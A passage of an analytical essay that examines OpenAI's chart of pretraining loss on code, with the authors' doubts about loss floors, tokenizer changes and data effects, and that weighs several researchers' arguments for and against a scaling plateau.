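OpenAI's score on the ECI rose by 27 points from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, while the loss barely changed. For comparison, the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 is 20 points. Mowshowitz concludes that, apart from GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from training after pretraining. GPT-5's base model probably belongs to the flat stretch, which would make it worse at predicting code than GPT-4.5's, yet the finished GPT-5 scored 12.4 points more than GPT-4.5.

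Then the loss fell sharply in 2026, while the ECI record kept rising at about the same speed as before, at least until June. Over these years, the slope of one measure would have been a poor predictor of the slope of the other.

Pachocki responds that pretraining creates latent abilities, which later training and prompting bring out. GPT-4 could already make good use of chain-of-thought reasoning, so OpenAI could spend the next few years developing reasoning models from base models of similar quality. On that view, progress in those years relied on latent abilities that GPT-4's pretraining had already created, and the better base models of 2026 have created new ones. DeepSeek's large gain from a small amount of RL fits this account, as does the finding that a small model's pretraining loss predicts its performance after a lot of RL.

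He also claims that abilities appear as the loss passes particular values, which is harder to accept. OpenAI had given its models open problems in mathematics for more than a year, and they began to produce groundbreaking results after an upgrade to a model with a loss of about 0.76. Based on recent progress, Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. But Mowshowitz quotes the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who remarks that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Mowshowitz also asks how much of the correlation between loss and abilities exists only because everything improves over time. The model with a loss of 0.76 may have differed from its predecessor in both RL and pretraining, so its mathematical results can't show what the lower loss contributed.

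Pachocki acknowledges that log-perplexity misses the gains from chain-of-thought reasoning and doesn't correspond directly to any task people care about. According to PYMNTS, researchers at Google DeepMind say that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate. A model's score also improves when it correctly predicts the mistakes in a text.

### Four doubts about the chart

The first doubt is about the loss floor, which OpenAI says it doesn't know. The table uses several possible values to show how much the floor matters. It assumes that reducible loss falls as a power law in effective compute, with the exponent of 0.178 from Besiroglu and colleagues' refit. That exponent comes from general text, so the numbers are only illustrative for code.

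| Assumed floor | Fall in reducible loss from 0.91 to 0.76 | Effective compute needed for that fall | Further increase needed to reach 0.69 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 29% | 7 times | 3 times |
| 0.50 | 37% | 13 times | 6 times |
| 0.60 | 48% | 40 times | 25 times |
| 0.65 | 58% | 125 times | 290 times |

The same fall of 0.15 could represent a modest advance or a huge one. If the floor is 0.65, the next 0.07 will take more than twice as large a multiple as the last 0.15, so the chart will flatten even if the scaling curve holds. Pachocki writes that progress on the measure will appear to slow near the floor, while smaller gains will correspond to larger leaps in intelligence. The slowing follows from the formula, but the larger leaps are a prediction about ability that no one has tested.

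A frontier that cut its reducible loss by 34% a year, as in the earlier worked example, would cut it by 77% in three and a half years. OpenAI took about that long to get from GPT-4 to 0.76, and its reducible loss fell by less than 77% for every floor in the table. On these assumptions, the steep fall in 2026 partly made up for the three slow years before it.

The change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o is another possible distortion. If each token from the new tokenizer holds 5% more code on average, a model as good as GPT-4 would have a loss of about 0.96 per token instead of 0.91. A later model that still measured 0.91 would be about 5% better, and that hidden gain would be more than half as large as the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

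The true effect is probably smaller, because OpenAI's code presumably contains little Chinese or Arabic. MIT Technology Review's *GPT-4o's Chinese token-training data is polluted by spam and porn websites* (2024) describes a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, about a quarter of them in languages other than English. An investor who analysed it thought its main effect was to lower costs in those languages. A change made in May 2024 can make the years after GPT-4 look flatter than they were, but it can't explain a fall in 2026. OpenAI could remove the doubt by reporting the loss per byte of text, which doesn't depend on how a tokenizer splits the text. Suleyman suggests the same unit for comparing companies.

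Ord worries that the shape of the chart is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz, who reports this concern without giving Ord's reasons, doubts it but thinks it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits to having only a small amount of held-out data. A small sample makes each value less certain, but it has less effect on the differences between models, because all the models are tested on the same code and an unusually hard file raises all their losses together. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain a fall of 0.15, though it could easily change the order of two models with similar losses.

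A change in the training data seems to me a more serious possibility. If OpenAI trained its 2026 models on a larger share of code, their loss on code would fall faster than their loss on other text. AI systems also write a growing share of software. If a model wrote some of OpenAI's test code, newer models trained on similar output might predict it more easily. Either effect would make the chart a worse measure of general progress, though neither would make it wrong about code. Pachocki acknowledges the general problem in a footnote, where he writes that the loss of GPT-2 and GPT-3 on code is weak evidence of their abilities, given their training data. He suggests comparing them with modern models on general text.

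Microsoft's result is mild evidence against one possible artefact, a leak of OpenAI's code into OpenAI's own training data. If that had happened, we would expect OpenAI's models to do much better on the code than another company's model, but Microsoft's MAI-2 Base did about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft is OpenAI's long-standing partner, though, so a test by a more distant competitor would be a stronger check. The best check would be a chart of the same base models on several kinds of recent text.

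### What the chart can say about a plateau

Raschka takes OpenAI's chart as confirmation that pretraining is not plateauing, which he had "kept saying last year". He is right about 2026. If the wall meant that OpenAI could no longer build a base model that predicts the company's code better, the chart refutes that claim, unless the fall it shows is an artefact.

The chart supports his argument less well for 2025, the year he was making it. OpenAI's loss was mostly flat that year, except for GPT-4.5. Raschka plausibly attributes this to companies and the public paying more attention to reasoning and to the software around the models. But a plateau caused by a lack of attention looks the same on a chart of loss over time as one caused by a lack of ideas.

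Extending the chart forwards would be risky too. If the figures had been public in late 2025, a straight line through OpenAI's results since GPT-4 would have predicted almost no improvement in 2026. A line through only the 2026 results predicts a rapid fall, but whether that happens depends on what OpenAI does next.

Suppose two hypothetical companies each cut their loss from 0.91 to 0.76 in a year, with a floor of 0.60. One keeps its recipe and uses 40 times the compute. The other keeps its compute the same and finds methods that are 40 times as efficient. Their charts of loss over time are identical, but they need different things to reach 0.69. The first company needs another 25-fold increase in compute, which it may not be able to afford. The second needs either methods that are another 25 times as efficient or enough money to scale up a recipe it has never tried at a larger size.

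Raschka's proposed chart, with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, would show the difference between these companies. The first company's models would lie along a slope, while the second's would form a vertical drop. OpenAI says the real cause was mostly long-term research and investment in compute. It says automation played a smaller part, though AI systems have already contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. "Long-term research and investment in compute" could describe either invented company or anything in between.

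Compute figures would be especially useful for models with equal losses, because comparing those models doesn't require knowing the floor or the exponent. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 have similar losses and came out more than a year apart. If GPT-5.5's base model took a tenth of the compute, OpenAI's pretraining methods became about ten times as efficient in between, at least for predicting code. If it took the same amount, they hardly improved. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 would allow the same comparison over a longer period, though the tokenizer change would make the result less precise.

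Even the FLOP chart wouldn't be a scaling curve, because a scaling curve would require OpenAI to publish the losses of smaller runs with the same recipe, as it did for GPT-4. OpenAI surely has such runs, since it would be reckless to start its largest training run without them.

Future flat stretches may also be deliberate. Pachocki wants developers to agree on a loss that they won't go below until they can understand and monitor their models better. He hasn't proposed a first limit or a date. If companies agreed to stop at 0.70, for example, the frontier of loss would flatten there, and a reader who saw only the chart could mistake the safety agreement for a natural limit on scaling.

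### Sceptics who aren't predicting a stop

Marcus has argued for years that scaling wouldn't lead to AGI, and in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling* (2026) he writes that "it hasn't". He cites Altman's bet that researchers can still find a new architecture that improves on the Transformer as much as the Transformer improved on the LSTM. He also counts Sutskever, former Meta chief AI scientist Yann LeCun, and Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis among those who no longer believe in pure scaling.

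This claim is about where scaling leads, and it could be true even if none of the four walls existed. Loss could fall as the curve predicts and ability could improve with it, but the result could still fall short of AGI. Altman's remark doesn't show that the present curve is failing. The Transformer replaced the LSTM because it did better, and in Gundlach's small experiments the LSTM's loss was still falling smoothly with compute. But Marcus has a good point about investment. If developers expect the largest gains to come from an architecture that nobody has found yet, spending a trillion dollars on data centres is a bet that someone will find it or that present methods will be good enough without it.

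Sara Hooker, who led the research lab of the AI company Cohere before co-founding her own company, makes a more technical case in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025). She argues that the relation between training compute and performance is uncertain and changing quickly, and that an obsession with size has drawn money and talent away from better ideas. Small recent models often beat much larger old ones. For example, Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters outperforms the older Falcon with 180 billion. Scaling laws predict loss much better than they predict the abilities people want. Developers can also now improve a model without pretraining a bigger one, by training it on the outputs of a stronger model, connecting it to tools or using more compute when it answers.

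Her doubts about predicting abilities bear on whether lower loss still brings useful gains, and the difficulty of forecasting test scores supports them. Her comparison of small and large models, however, is between two different recipes. Llama 3 8B had 22 times fewer parameters than Falcon, but Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, Llama took about a fifth of Falcon's compute, which is still an impressive reduction. Within Meta's recipe, the 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 do better than the 8-billion-parameter version, so size still helped.

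Hooker's argument works best as advice about what to buy. If methods become three times as efficient each year, a developer that waits about two years can get results that would cost ten times as much today. Paying for scale now therefore gives a developer a two-year lead, which may be worth billions to a company racing its rivals, but a university or a small country would often do better to wait. This advice holds even if the scaling curve never bends, though it is weaker if efficiency gains depend on somebody continuing to scale.

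Sutskever's position has changed since he spoke to Reuters in 2024. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes him dividing the field's history into an age of research, from 2012 to 2020, and an age of scaling, from 2020 to 2025. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that now "it's back to the age of research again, just with big computers". He said that pretraining had given companies a safe way to turn money into better models, but that the supply of text is finite. Compute is already so large that he doubts another hundredfold increase would transform what models can do. He also said that models generalise much worse than people, because they excel on tests but make elementary mistakes in ordinary work.

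The claim that the supply of text is finite is about inputs. The rest of the argument is a judgement about how much ability more scale would bring, since nobody has tried a hundredfold increase. Sutskever expects progress to come from new recipes and doesn't predict that the frontier will flatten. OpenAI credits both research and compute for its 2026 models, which is compatible with his view but also with the view that most of the progress came from scaling. Sutskever has a stake in the question, because his company has far less compute than OpenAI or Google and can compete only if ideas matter more than compute. The large companies have the opposite stake, because they need investors to pay for data centres. Transformer's own assessment is that there is little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon.

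The version of this argument with the most institutional backing comes from Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years. Constantin's *Stanford AI100 report* (2026), an article on the technology site The Next Web, summarises the findings that the panel published in November 2026. The twelve panellists, who included Hooker, credit scaling with the main advances of the past five years, but they find that developers are running short of new, high-quality data and that compute for the leading models costs too much. They expect the next advances to come from smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason.

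This is a claim about inputs, and the panel supports it with economic evidence. "AI is not yet paying its way," the panel writes. Investment in data centres and chips has surpassed earlier booms, but the benefits don't yet show up in national statistics or companies' returns. Constantin adds political opposition as an obstacle, noting that American voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in the same month.

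Those facts are good reasons to think that compute can't keep growing fivefold a year for long. They don't show that growth has stopped, and record investment suggests that it hasn't. A technology can also lose money for years and still attract funding if investors expect later profits. The best evidence for this wall would be falling chip orders, cancelled data centres or a series of leading models trained with no more compute than their predecessors. The last of these could mislead, because GPT-5 would have counted as such a model, and Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI had a cheaper way to get the same performance.

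The 2026 AI Index, an annual survey from the same Stanford institute that houses AI100, concluded that AI capabilities are advancing quickly (Stanford HAI, 2026). Readers of The Next Web's headline that scaling is "running out of road" could easily think that AI has stopped improving. The AI Index's conclusion is compatible with the AI100 panel's, because the index describes how good the best models have become, while the panel doubts that developers can keep paying for improvement as they have so far.
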